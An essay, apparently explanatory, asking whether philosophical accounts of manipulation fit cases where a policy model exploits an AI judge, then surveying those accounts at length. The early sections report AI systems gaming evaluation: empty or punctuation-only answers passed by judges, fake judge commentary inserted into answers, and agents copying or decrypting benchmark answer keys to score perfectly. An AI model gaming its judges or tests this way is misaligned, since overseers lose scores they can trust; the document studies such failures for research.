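# Do definitions of human manipulation apply when an AI model exploits an AI judge?

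## What an AI judge is and how a model comes to exploit it

An AI judge is a language model prompted to assess whether an output, usually another model's, is correct or good. Developers use AI judges to evaluate finished models and, increasingly, to provide the reward signal in training. Judges make mistakes, and a model that benefits from their approval can come to produce the outputs they judge wrongly. Researchers describe this in terms borrowed from dealings between people, saying that the model fools, games or manipulates the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists "judge manipulation" among the typical patterns. But philosophers, researchers and lawmakers wrote their definitions of manipulation for cases where the target is a person. Whether those definitions apply when one model exploits another depends a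 good deal on how the exploitation comes about.

### Why models score other models

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy model) produces outputs, something scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This takes a great many scores. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes a small experiment that trained a policy model for 300 steps with 256 answers per step, so each run needed 76,800 scores. Human graders can't keep up that rate for long, and they are expensive.

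Where a question has a definite answer, a short program can compare the model's answer with a reference. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that the common rule-based checkers for mathematics reject about 14 per cent of correct answers, because a rule written for "3 hours" may not match "180 minutes". The share rejected grew as the policy model got stronger, and on general science questions the rules recognised fewer than 60 per cent of correct answers. A language model can recognise that the two durations are equal, so an AI judge can improve on rules. When Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected, the policy model they trained averaged 57.3 per cent on a set of mathematics benchmarks, 2.3 points more than with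 rules alone.

Much other work has no reference answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), give the examples of summarizing long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Model judges are also used because some tasks are too ambiguous for fixed rules, according to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its screens. Kenton and colleagues also think it natural for developers to use the previous generation of models to judge the next, in which case the judge will often be weaker than the model it judges.

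An AI overseer is any AI system that scores or watches another model on behalf of people or an organisation, called its principal. Overseers come in three main designs. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then gives any new response a number, with no explanation. An AI judge is a general language model that follows written instructions; it reads the question, the answer and sometimes a reference, and returns a verdict, often after a page of written reasoning. A monitor checks a model's actions or reasoning for misbehaviour, and its output need not be used in training. Papers use these names loosely, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses "LLM-judge" for both reward models and prompted judges. The difference matters for manipulation because an AI judge that writes out its reasons at least looks like something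 one could reason with, and a reward model does not.

### From a verdict to a changed model

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest arrangement. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy model's response, and replies yes (a reward of 1) or no (a reward of 0).

The training algorithm then has to turn ones and zeros into adjustments. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly the algorithm pushes the model towards that answer or away from it. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, each accepted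 answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of those gets about 0.5. If it gives all eight the same verdict, the model learns nothing from the group.

The reward does not record why the judge accepted an answer, so an accepted wrong answer gets the same credit as a right one, and the algorithm makes both more likely. Under the formula, this does the most harm on hard questions. The policy model rarely earns a reward on these by answering correctly, so an accepted wrong answer may be the only success in its group and receive a very large advantage. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard questions that it had on easy ones, and exploitation took hold only on the hard ones.

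Researchers can tell that a model has exploited a judge only if they know which answers are right. Ground truth is whether an answer is actually correct, determined independently of the judge. Experimenters like mathematics because they can look up the ground truth, which they then keep out of training. Kenton and colleagues use it only for measurement, reasonably arguing that anyone who had such labels for a real task would train on them directly. When nobody has these labels, researchers use a better judge instead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with the unanimous verdict of three frontier models, and treats that panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth".

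Ground truth lets researchers compute a judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. The rate depends on which wrong answers the judge sees, so a single figure is misleading. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that other researchers had fine-tuned for marking mathematics with the original model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted a lone punctuation mark as the solution to 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original. The policy model came to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three hard-question runs and the original in one. Huang and colleagues had earlier found the same reversal, in that high accuracy on a fixed test set does not predict how well a judge will hold up once a model trains against it.

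Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting errors in the scoring rather than by doing the intended task. Wang and colleagues use $r^{*}(x,y)$ for how well output $y$ does what the developers want on task $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for the score the developers can compute. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that raise $\tilde{r}$ but lower $r^{*}$. In practice, it shows up as diverging scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, for example, policy models trained against ordinary judges got steadily higher scores from those judges, but their scores from a stronger judge not used in their training eventually fell.

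The formal definition requires a loss of real performance, which seems too strict for the question of manipulation. A policy model is still exploiting a judge that accepts more and more of its wrong answers, even if the model gets no worse at the task.

### How training finds a loophole

A judge may have dozens of blind spots, but a policy model will typically exploit only one or two. Lyu and colleagues explain which ones by noting that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy model produces it and the judge accepts it. A pattern's exposure is the rate at which the model produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. If a training step has 256 answers, a pattern that makes up 2 per cent of them and that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time earns about three rewards. A pattern that makes up half a per cent of the answers and that the judge accepts 90 per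 cent of the time earns about one. Training should therefore favour the first pattern, although the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

The experimenters tested this in 36 training runs with seven judges. The model came to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most readily in only six of the 12. In two further runs, the experimenters blocked a winning pattern by rule, and a different pattern took over 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

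Lyu and colleagues used a small policy model and planted the patterns by mixing examples into its earlier training. Without those examples, the model produced one of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for training to reinforce it. Their result is good evidence about which loophole comes to dominate when several are available, but not about how often one arises without planting. The training run in which Zhao and colleagues first noticed the problem shows that this can happen.

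A model can come to exploit an AI judge without training, that is, without anyone updating its weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on commercial systems that review contracts and code, describes loops in which one model rewrites another's instructions and the system keeps whichever version scores best. One such loop produced instructions to wrap every explanation in stock phrases that an AI judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

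The process described so far doesn't require a policy model to have any idea that a judge exists, because blind variation and a reward are enough. Wang and colleagues think that capable models also come to treat the evaluator as an object separate from the task. If they are right, the same behaviour may have quite different causes in different models.

### Four cases

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a policy model had to work out how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these to get 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters, which saw the working but no reference answer, accepted the result.

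Zhao and colleagues found that their policy model had stopped doing mathematics and was returning only a short phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. A 72-billion-parameter judge kept marking these empty answers correct, even though it had the reference answers. Lyu and colleagues checked two newer judges, both released in 2026. One accepted a lone symbol on 84.7 per cent of problems, while the other accepted hardly any empty answers.

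Kenton and colleagues trained a policy model against a weaker judge, and the model began to insert commentary, written as if by the judge, into its answers. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost every answer contained such commentary, and these answers tended to receive high rewards even when they were wrong.

The judge plays a very different part in Wahi's example of the copied answer key. An agent reviewed commercial contracts in a benchmark of 47 cases, and an AI judge checked each finding against a written expectation. The agent had tools for reading files, and earlier evaluation results were still in its workspace. When it found a task ambiguous, it listed the directory, opened the old results, read what the current case expected and returned that text word for word. Its recorded reasoning included the sentence "We will output this exact string." It scored 47 out of 47.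 Without the old files and the tools, the same agent scored 68.1 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, but repeat runs usually changed a score by one case at most, so chance does not explain the 32-point gap. Across six benchmarks, the runs with access all scored 100 per cent, and those without it scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent.

A mistake in one of the 47 cases revealed the exploit. The expected answer was that an ordinary full stop in a standard preamble was a fatal violation. The agent passed that case, even though no honest reading of the contract would produce that finding.

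A frontier model has done something similar. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public register of AI incidents, records that Anthropic's model detected that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. According to the news site The Decoder, the model found the encryption method and password in public code and wrote its own program to use them. When its web tool could not handle the encrypted file, it found another copy elsewhere and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

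Wang and colleagues distinguish exploits of the evaluator from exploits of the environment around it, such as files, tests and logs. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between exploiting the checker's standard of correctness and interfering with the checking process. Copying the answer key is an exploit of the environment, even though the agent only read the key and altered nothing.

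### Two halves of one question

Whether these are cases of manipulation depends on two questions. The first is whether a judge of this kind can be manipulated. On many accounts, manipulation between people works by bypassing reason, which means influencing someone without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons. An AI judge would need that capacity, or something that serves the same function, for anyone to bypass it. The second question is whether a trained model can be the manipulator. We usually assume that a person who manipulates has some aim, but a pattern that spread because it happened to earn rewards may have no aim behind it.

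In these cases, the judge's failure and the policy model's purpose occur separately. The judge plainly failed in the case of the empty answer, which a policy model could give without any purpose. In the answer key case, the agent wrote down its plan and carried it out, but the judge made no obvious mistake, since the finding it checked matched the expected one. If the exploit deceived anyone, it deceived the people who read the score.

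If an AI judge weighs reasons, and something can bypass that weighing, then it is worth applying the definitions of manipulation from philosophy and law, the tests psychologists use to find out what sways people, and remedies such as letting an opponent reply. If it does not, it is better treated as a faulty measuring instrument, which one calibrates, repairs or stops relying on. Choosing the wrong view may lead to the wrong remedy. Clearing the old files out of the workspace stopped the copying but would do nothing about the wrong sum. A critic arguing the other side might well catch the wrong sum, but would find little to object to in an answer that matches the key.

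## Choosing a definition of manipulation

Philosophers started publishing papers on how to define manipulation only in the 1970s, and they still disagree. Some definitions apply only to a target with feelings or a will that can weaken, while others apply to any target that can draw right or wrong conclusions from evidence. A policy model's exploitation of an AI judge might therefore count as manipulation under one definition but not another.

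*An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) distinguishes manipulation as handling, as when a worker manipulates heavy machinery, from manipulation as influence over someone's psychology, which Cohen thinks occurs only between people. A policy model that gets wrong answers past a judge has certainly manipulated it in the first sense. The dispute is about whether it has also manipulated the judge in the psychological sense.

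Philosophers usually test a definition by checking whether it sorts cases the way intuition does. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, warn that these intuitions may belong to a narrow group, mostly educated people in rich Western countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) has a useful set of cases in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and reasoning with her has failed. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. A definition of manipulation should cover most of these tactics without also covering a smile at a shop clerk.

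### Bypassing reason

Manipulation is said to bypass a person's capacity to weigh reasons. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes people with this capacity as able to revise their beliefs by the rules of logic, compare options with what they believe and value, adjust to new information, and act on their judgement of what they have most reason to do.

On the strict version of the account, manipulation requires that this capacity play no part in what the target does. The usual example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a hidden message to drink Coke sends someone to the fridge without thinking. Gorin adds a case from the literature on free will, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder. These are clear cases of manipulation, but they are mostly imaginary, and the strict version excludes nearly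 everything else. Tonya still deliberates when Irving nags her or makes her feel guilty. Voters also deliberate in Gorin's example of a sceptical candidate who quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. His tactic works only if they infer that he shares their values.

The strict version presupposes a target with two things: a capacity to weigh reasons, and a route to action that avoids it.

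A looser version defines manipulation by the target's lack of awareness. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, write that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon tells them the survival rate instead of the matching death rate, and few would notice that the wording had influenced them.

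Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the hidden-influence account. Jongepier and Klenk point out that people can know someone is working on their guilt and still feel guilty and give in. A defender of the account might reply that an open guilt trip is coercion, but that seems too strong a word for what a sulking friend does. Others say that the manipulator's intentions must be hidden, even if the influence is not. That fails for a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager's intentions are obvious.

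Susser and colleagues' account assumes that the target has conscious attention, since only such a target can fail to notice an influence in the relevant way. Taken literally, the account implies that an AI judge can be manipulated only if it is conscious. One could weaken "aware" to mean only that the influence appears somewhere in the target's deliberation, but this is not quite what they proposed.

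A third version accepts that the target deliberates and is aware of doing so, but holds that the manipulator introduces something non-rational into the process. In Joseph Raz's phrase, manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This covers more of Irving's tactics, but also many influences that nobody minds. A graphic warning about smoking may tell smokers nothing new and still move them. Someone who dresses up for an interview gives the employer little evidence of how they will look on a normal workday. Cohen thinks the problem extends to all speech, which would count as manipulation if every such influence did. For example, "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer. The listener can tell which it is from the delivery, but the delivery is not a reason that anyone can assess.

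The obvious fix is to count some appeals to emotion as rational, but that requires already knowing which ones are rational, which the definition was supposed to settle.

### Manipulating with good reasons

Gorin argues that it is mistaken to define manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, because one person can manipulate another using only good reasons. He considers each possible meaning of "bypass or subvert" and gives a case of manipulation that does not fit it.

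Since bypassing is too strict, he turns to subverting. This might mean producing a state of mind that stops the target from reasoning properly, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill. But a manipulator can also exploit a flaw that the target already has. In one of Gorin's cases, a doctor thinks that treating a 90-year-old patient would be futile, but she insists on it. Instead of telling her that 90 per cent of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10 per cent do not, and she decides that it is too risky. He relies on knowing how people respond to each way of putting the number, and creates no fear or compulsion. Many exploits of AI judges are closer to this case than to the security bill, since the model learns in training to exploit a flaw that the judge already has.

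Subverting might instead mean preventing the target's reasoning from serving its purpose, whoever is responsible for the flaw. If that purpose is to help people achieve their own ends, the definition now covers the doctor. It does not cover James, who stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. James presents him with the best arguments against God's existence, intending that he kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over carefully and takes his own life. Nothing interfered with his reasoning, and his conclusion followed from his beliefs.

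One could say that reasoning should do more than this and guide people to what they really have reason to do. Jacques was wrong to think that a life without God is not worth living, and James exploited the error. Claudia Mills (1995) takes a similar view. She says that manipulators offer "bad reasons, disguised as good", and that they treat reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Gorin accepts the second claim and uses it to argue against the first, since someone who cares only about whether a reason works will use a good one whenever it works better.

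Gorin describes two cases in which someone seems to manipulate people, even though those people do what they have good reason to do, and do it for those reasons. In the first, a speaker plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To make you believe it, the speaker spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check, but then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the second, a candidate cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, which her voters oppose. She campaigns on the most popular policies, which Gorin stipulates are also the right ones. She argues for them well, wins, and then turns to emissions.

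The planned lie is a stronger case against the older view than the candidate's campaign. The candidate's voters did not know what the campaign was for, so a defender of the older view could say that she hid the most important reason from them. That reply is harder to make about the planned lie, because the speaker never told the lie and the advice was sound. A defender could still insist that the speaker was only preparing to manipulate you. But Gorin asks how you would react if you found the plan in the speaker's journal a year later, and "You were manipulating me all that time" does seem the natural complaint.

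Others have reached similar conclusions. Breakey (2023) describes a case in which Anna gives Bob only accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes. She withholds some facts because she expects them to mislead him, and Breakey holds that this too is manipulation. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a politician who wins office with good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it.

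If these judgements are right, examining the target will not always reveal manipulation. The politician's voters hear the same arguments and reason in the same way as they would if she were sincere. Only her motives differ, and whether a trained model has motives does not depend on what its judge can do.

### Interfering with the response to reasons

To track reasons is to reach a verdict that changes when the relevant evidence changes, and not otherwise. Several philosophers now define manipulation as interference with tracking reasons. On this view, manipulation works against reason but doesn't have to bypass it. In later work, Gorin calls manipulation influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Jason Hanna (2015) describes at least some manipulation as the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. The harmless smile doesn't count as manipulation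 on this account, provided it doesn't make the clerk's deliberation worse.

Gorin's full definition, which Cohen quotes, has four alternatives. A manipulator deliberately influences someone, without coercion, to do something, and also meets one of these conditions:

1. The manipulator believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. The manipulator believes that the target has sufficient reason, but is not motivated by that.
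3. The target's reason does motivate the manipulator, who nevertheless leads the target to act for some other reason.
4. The manipulator uses a means of influence that does not reliably track reasons, such as a framing effect, a default setting or background music.

The first three definitions depend on what the manipulator believes or wants. The fourth is the one to test on an AI judge, because it concerns the means of influence, and an experimenter can use the same means with good and bad answers. Cohen objects that this definition covers too much. A friendly pat on the shoulder encourages a colleague whether or not she has reason to be encouraged, and nobody would call it manipulation. Much of the influence between colleagues has nothing to do with reasons and isn't supposed to. But the objection has less force for a judge whose only task is to assess an answer, because an answer should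 win approval only by being good.

Cohen also complains that the definition does not tell us when ulterior motives matter. Suppose David hopes to meet Dina's friend at a party. If Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully says she would make useful contacts there, his hope seems irrelevant. If he approaches her with the same advice, knowing that she is attracted to him, he seems to be manipulating her. We tell these cases apart using the understanding of manipulation we already had, rather than the definition.

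Massimo Renzo (2025) has the most developed account of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. People try to respond adequately to their reasons for action, and on Renzo's account a manipulator intentionally interferes so that they fall short. The target may then fail to do what they have reason to do, or may do it for the wrong reason. The manipulator's plan depends on the target's own deliberation. Iago, for instance, leaves a handkerchief where it will look like evidence of an affair, and needs Othello to draw the conclusion. Renzo infers that manipulation does not bypass the target's capacity to respond to reasons, which is "not extinguished, but exploited".

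Renzo and Gorin both reject the bypassing account but disagree on what should replace it. Renzo thinks manipulation requires the target's response to reasons to go wrong somewhere. Gorin's example of the planned liar is awkward for this view, because the listener trusts a person who has given every reason for trust. Renzo might reply that the listener trusts for the wrong reason, but it is hard to say what a better reason would have been.

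If an AI judge has some capacity to weigh reasons, the two accounts disagree about which exploits manipulate it. When a judge accepts a lone punctuation mark as the solution to a problem, the mark may well trigger approval without any weighing. Under the strict bypassing account, this would be close to a perfect case of manipulation, the nearest thing in practice to the imaginary subliminal advertisement. Under Renzo's account, it would not be manipulation at all, because the policy model made no use of the judge's reasoning. With the children's pictures, where the judge read through the working and accepted a wrong total, Renzo's account would find manipulation and the strict bypassing account would not. "Bypassing rational agency" is therefore an unsafe definition to import from the human case, since philosophers disagree about whether manipulating people involves it.

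Reason-tracking definitions also need to specify which reasons count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reasons may be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and so on, and that these accounts are hard to assess until their defenders choose among them. The choice matters in the contract-review case, where the answer key wrongly treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. The judge's verdict tracked the key perfectly but did not track the contract. Anyone applying a reason-tracking definition to a judge must therefore first decide whether its reasons are those in its instructions or those that bear on the truth.

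### Trickery

Trickery is influence that works by inducing a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. Noggle (1996) proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make theirs violate those norms. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. The motivating example is again Iago, who leaves Othello with false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. On this account, a graphic warning about smoking need not be manipulative, because it may bring a smoker's fear closer to what the real danger warrants.

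Mills's definition, on which manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones, belongs to the same family. Anne Barnhill (2014) adds that the result is typically not in the target's self-interest, a condition that an AI judge could meet only if it had interests. Defenders of these definitions also disagree about whose standards matter. Noggle and Mills require the influencer to regard the belief or reason as faulty, while Hanna requires it to actually be faulty. A wrong answer that a judge accepts would easily meet Hanna's standard, but it would meet Noggle's only if the policy model in some sense took the answer to be wrong.

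Pressure is the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation requires trickery. In a case from Klenk, a husband who cooks badly tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. She may correctly believe him, and her fear for him may be appropriate. This is clearly manipulation, even though he has not tricked her.

Cohen describes a case of manipulation without pressure. Gabby is indifferent between options A and D, and Daphne would profit from D. Daphne gives her good reasons to choose B. Once Gabby is used to B, Daphne gives her good reasons to move to C, and later to D. Gabby makes no mistake at any step and ends up with an option she was content with from the start, but Daphne has used her in a plan she didn't know about. Cohen also thinks that one can deceive without manipulating. A man in a foul mood falsely tells a passerby that he has no idea where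 the market is, only to avoid a conversation. The passerby now has a false belief, but the man wasn't trying to influence the passerby's thinking.

This last case matters for the simplest exploits. If an outright lie is not manipulation, then a policy model that states a wrong answer and gets it accepted has not obviously manipulated the judge, even if the judge has beliefs and one of them is now false. A defender of the trickery account can reply that deception is the plainest form of manipulation. Intuitions about the grumpy man are probably not firm enough to settle the disagreement.

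### Pressure and mistakes

Faden, Beauchamp and King (1986) place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. They describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused. He could say no, but it would be awkward. This kind of pressure, rather than trickery, explains why nagging, sulking and the threat about lunch are manipulative.

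Pressure leaves out too much to be a complete definition of manipulation. For example, it excludes mentioning an option first because people tend to choose the first one, which applies no pressure. The scale of pressure from persuasion to coercion is also unreliable. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who offers a million dollars for them to amuse himself. The offer may be much harder to refuse, yet people call the threat coercion and the offer manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on pressure claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

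The account assumes that the target can be made worse off and wants to avoid that. The patient, for example, wants to stay on good terms with his doctor. It is not clear what comparable concern a judge would have if it returns a verdict and never interacts with the policy model again.

Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This fits the cases better, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle (2025) proposes that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces a weak-willed choice, one that goes against the target's better judgement. On this view, someone who gives in to nagging still thinks that refusing would be better, but gives in because the nagging is unpleasant now.

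Cohen replies with an example about a family holiday. Your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While you are discussing it, your partner asks the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You judge, correctly, that going is now better than disappointing them. Your partner has left you no good way to refuse, but you have made no mistake and shown no weakness of will. Noggle could deny that this is manipulation, but most people recognise it as manipulation at once.

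Noggle also suggests that the mistake account can be put in terms of tracking reasons. This version is more useful for a target that may lack a will altogether, because it does not need a separate explanation of weakness of will. It also comes close to the accounts of the previous group.

### Operating someone as a mechanism

After going through these counterexamples, Cohen (2025) suspects that no definition will work. *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* starts instead from the observation that argument and other influence are usually mixed together. Cohen argues that such a mixture is often unremarkable, but that people begin to see it as manipulation if certain features of it are gradually changed. He says they then see one person operating another like a machine. He calls this metaphor mechanification and makes it part of the meaning of "manipulation".

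The features themselves form a cluster, which means that none is necessary and that a case with more of them is closer to the typical one. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, lists ten:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- the intensity of that intention
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
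- the effect on the target
- whether the influencer acts for their own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- how little one would expect such influence in the situation

This account handles the difficult cases well. Daphne's plan scores high on treating people as pawns and lack of transparency and low on subverting reason, while the grumpy man scores low on almost everything. But the account doesn't specify when influence becomes manipulation. It relies on perception, so two people who see a case differently have no further test to apply. This is a serious limitation for exploits of AI judges, because people's perceptions of them differ a good deal.

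The list is still useful as a set of questions. Four of the ten features (both kinds of intention, acting for one's own sake, and the larger plan) concern the influencer. A pattern that spread through training only because it earned rewards would seem to lack all four. At least three others apply only if the target has a psychology to enter, exploit or subvert.

The metaphor of operating a person like a machine implies that the person is being treated as something they are not. If an AI judge is only a machine, then exploiting it is literally operating a machine, and this is manipulation only in the sense that someone manipulates a crane or a fractured bone. The metaphor is apt only if the judge has some capacity that the exploit disregards.

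### Manipulating the situation

So far the manipulator has worked on the target's mind. Joel Rudinow (1978) described a manipulator who does this to only one of his two targets, in a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital, reports that he is suicidal and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act but admits him anyway, because the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone whom the police bring in with such a request.

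On every version of the trickery account, the malingerer has tricked the officer. He has not changed the psychiatrist's beliefs, which are true, and her reasoning is sound, since under the rules she should admit him. Yet he seems to have manipulated her too, by arranging matters so that her correct decision gave him what he wanted. The political scientist William Riker (1986) called this kind of manipulation "heresthetic", and his examples include gerrymandering and strategic voting.

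Philosophers disagree about whether "manipulation" should cover both kinds of influence. Mills prefers to keep the word for changes inside the person, but the line is hard to draw. Irving's threat to end the friendship changes Tonya's situation, because she can no longer do as she likes and keep her friend. Yet the threat seems to affect her mind at least as directly as the handkerchief, which is only an object in a room, affects Othello's. Cohen thinks that the two kinds blend into each other. He points out that much recent debate concerns "nudges", such as putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria, which influence people entirely by arranging their surroundings.

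Copying the answer key exploits the situation. Like the psychiatrist, the judge followed its rule, and it correctly reported a match. But the psychiatrist knew what was going on and would have refused if she could, whereas the judge had no information about where the finding came from. It wasn't fooled about the match, and it wasn't following the rule against its will. Anyone who looks only at the judge's reasoning in such a case will find nothing wrong, so classifying the case requires examining the whole arrangement, including the files, the rules and the people who wrote them.

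### What each account requires of the target

For an AI judge, the most practical starting point is the idea that manipulation involves a failure to track reasons. Researchers can test whether a verdict changes with the evidence without first deciding whether the judge is conscious, has emotions or can be weak-willed. Barnhill (2022) similarly suggests that applied ethicists identify the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation, and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem, before trying to agree on a definition.

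The idea may apply to too many things. A short program that compares an answer with a reference also gives verdicts that change, imperfectly, with the evidence, but few people would say that someone who got a wrong answer past it had manipulated it in the psychological sense. Failure to track reasons can show that an influence on a judge is of the right general kind, but to call it manipulation in the full sense, one would also have to show that the judge has more of what the other accounts require.

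| Account | What the target must have | Are verdicts that can track reasons enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bypassing | A capacity to weigh reasons, and a route to action that avoids it | No |
| Hidden influence | Conscious attention that an influence can escape | No |
| Non-rational influence | Deliberation that tone, emotion and the like can enter | Only if reaching a verdict involves deliberation |
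| Failing to track reasons | Verdicts that can track reasons | Yes |
| Exploiting agency (Renzo) | Agency, including efforts to respond to reasons for action | No |
| Trickery | Beliefs, desires, emotions or attention that can be faulty | Only if a verdict counts as a belief |
| Pressure | Something to lose, and concern about losing it | No |
| Mistake | Mental states that can be faulty, or a will that can weaken | Yes, if one states the account in terms of tracking reasons |
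| Cluster | No single feature, but a psychology makes a case more typical | Perhaps, as a marginal case |
| Manipulating the situation | A decision that rules or circumstances can determine | Yes, even if the verdict is correct |

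## Testing whether an AI judge has reasoning that can be bypassed

An exploit can bypass a judge's reasoning only if the judge has some. Sceptics say an AI judge has no beliefs or autonomy, so it has no rational agency to bypass, and a wrong verdict is just a malfunction. On a functional view, it matters only whether the judge's verdicts can track reasons, whatever the judge is made of and whether or not it is conscious. The same dispute runs throughout the study of language models, where some people credit the models with human-like capacities and others with shallow pattern matching. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces this split to old disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

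One can examine the judge without first deciding what the policy model is. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk argues that manipulating and being manipulated need separate accounts. Othello's jealousy would still be a product of manipulation if Iago turned out to be a robot, because of how the jealousy came about, even if the belief behind it happened to be true. Klenk's full account also requires that an injustice explain the belief, which rules out an AI judge unless it can be wronged. But one can still examine how the judge's verdict came about.

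### What it would take for a judge to have reasons

According to functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, in a brain or in anything else. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) applies this view to language models and borrows the standard of weak reasons-responsiveness from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent meets this standard if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it. The standard is low enough that a judge that approves nearly everything can meet it, provided there is some wrong answer it would reject because the answer is wrong. A judge that rejects answers at random does not meet the standard, even though it will reject some wrong ones.

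Sekatskaya thinks current models arguably meet the standard. Developers ask them to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims often conflict and no fixed rule settles the conflicts, so a model has to weigh what each aim requires in each case. Sekatskaya then suggests that a system able to respond to its users' reasons could also respond to its own. That is more doubtful, but an AI judge doesn't need reasons of its own to meet the standard, because its whole task is to respond to reasons that bear on someone else's answer.

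*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) calls a person with contradictory beliefs irrational, because the norms of rationality apply to them and they fall short. It calls a toaster arational, because those norms don't apply to it. The sceptic about AI judges thinks they are arational too.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model's internal states are beliefs depends on what those states are for. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing defective about imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not. In a model trained only to predict text, the function of the internal states is prediction, so on this argument even an accurate picture of the world inside the model is not a belief. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the states a new function, and then they may become beliefs.

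By this reasoning, a judge trained to give correct verdicts is a better candidate for having beliefs than most models. A general-purpose model with marking instructions is a weaker candidate, because its training also rewarded whatever human raters liked. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human feedback may tie a model only to what the raters believe. Under their argument, whether a judge has beliefs therefore depends on how it was trained, and one can't settle the question by looking at its verdicts.

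They also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a proposition $p$. One asks the model whether $p$ is the case, adds up its probabilities for all the ways of assenting, $as(p)$, does the same for dissenting, $ds(p)$, and ignores every other reply:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

For a judge that answers yes or no to "is this solution correct?", this measure of belief is almost the same as the verdict. An exploit that makes "yes" more likely would count as strengthening the judge's belief that the solution is correct. The measure assumes that the model has beliefs and doesn't lie about them.

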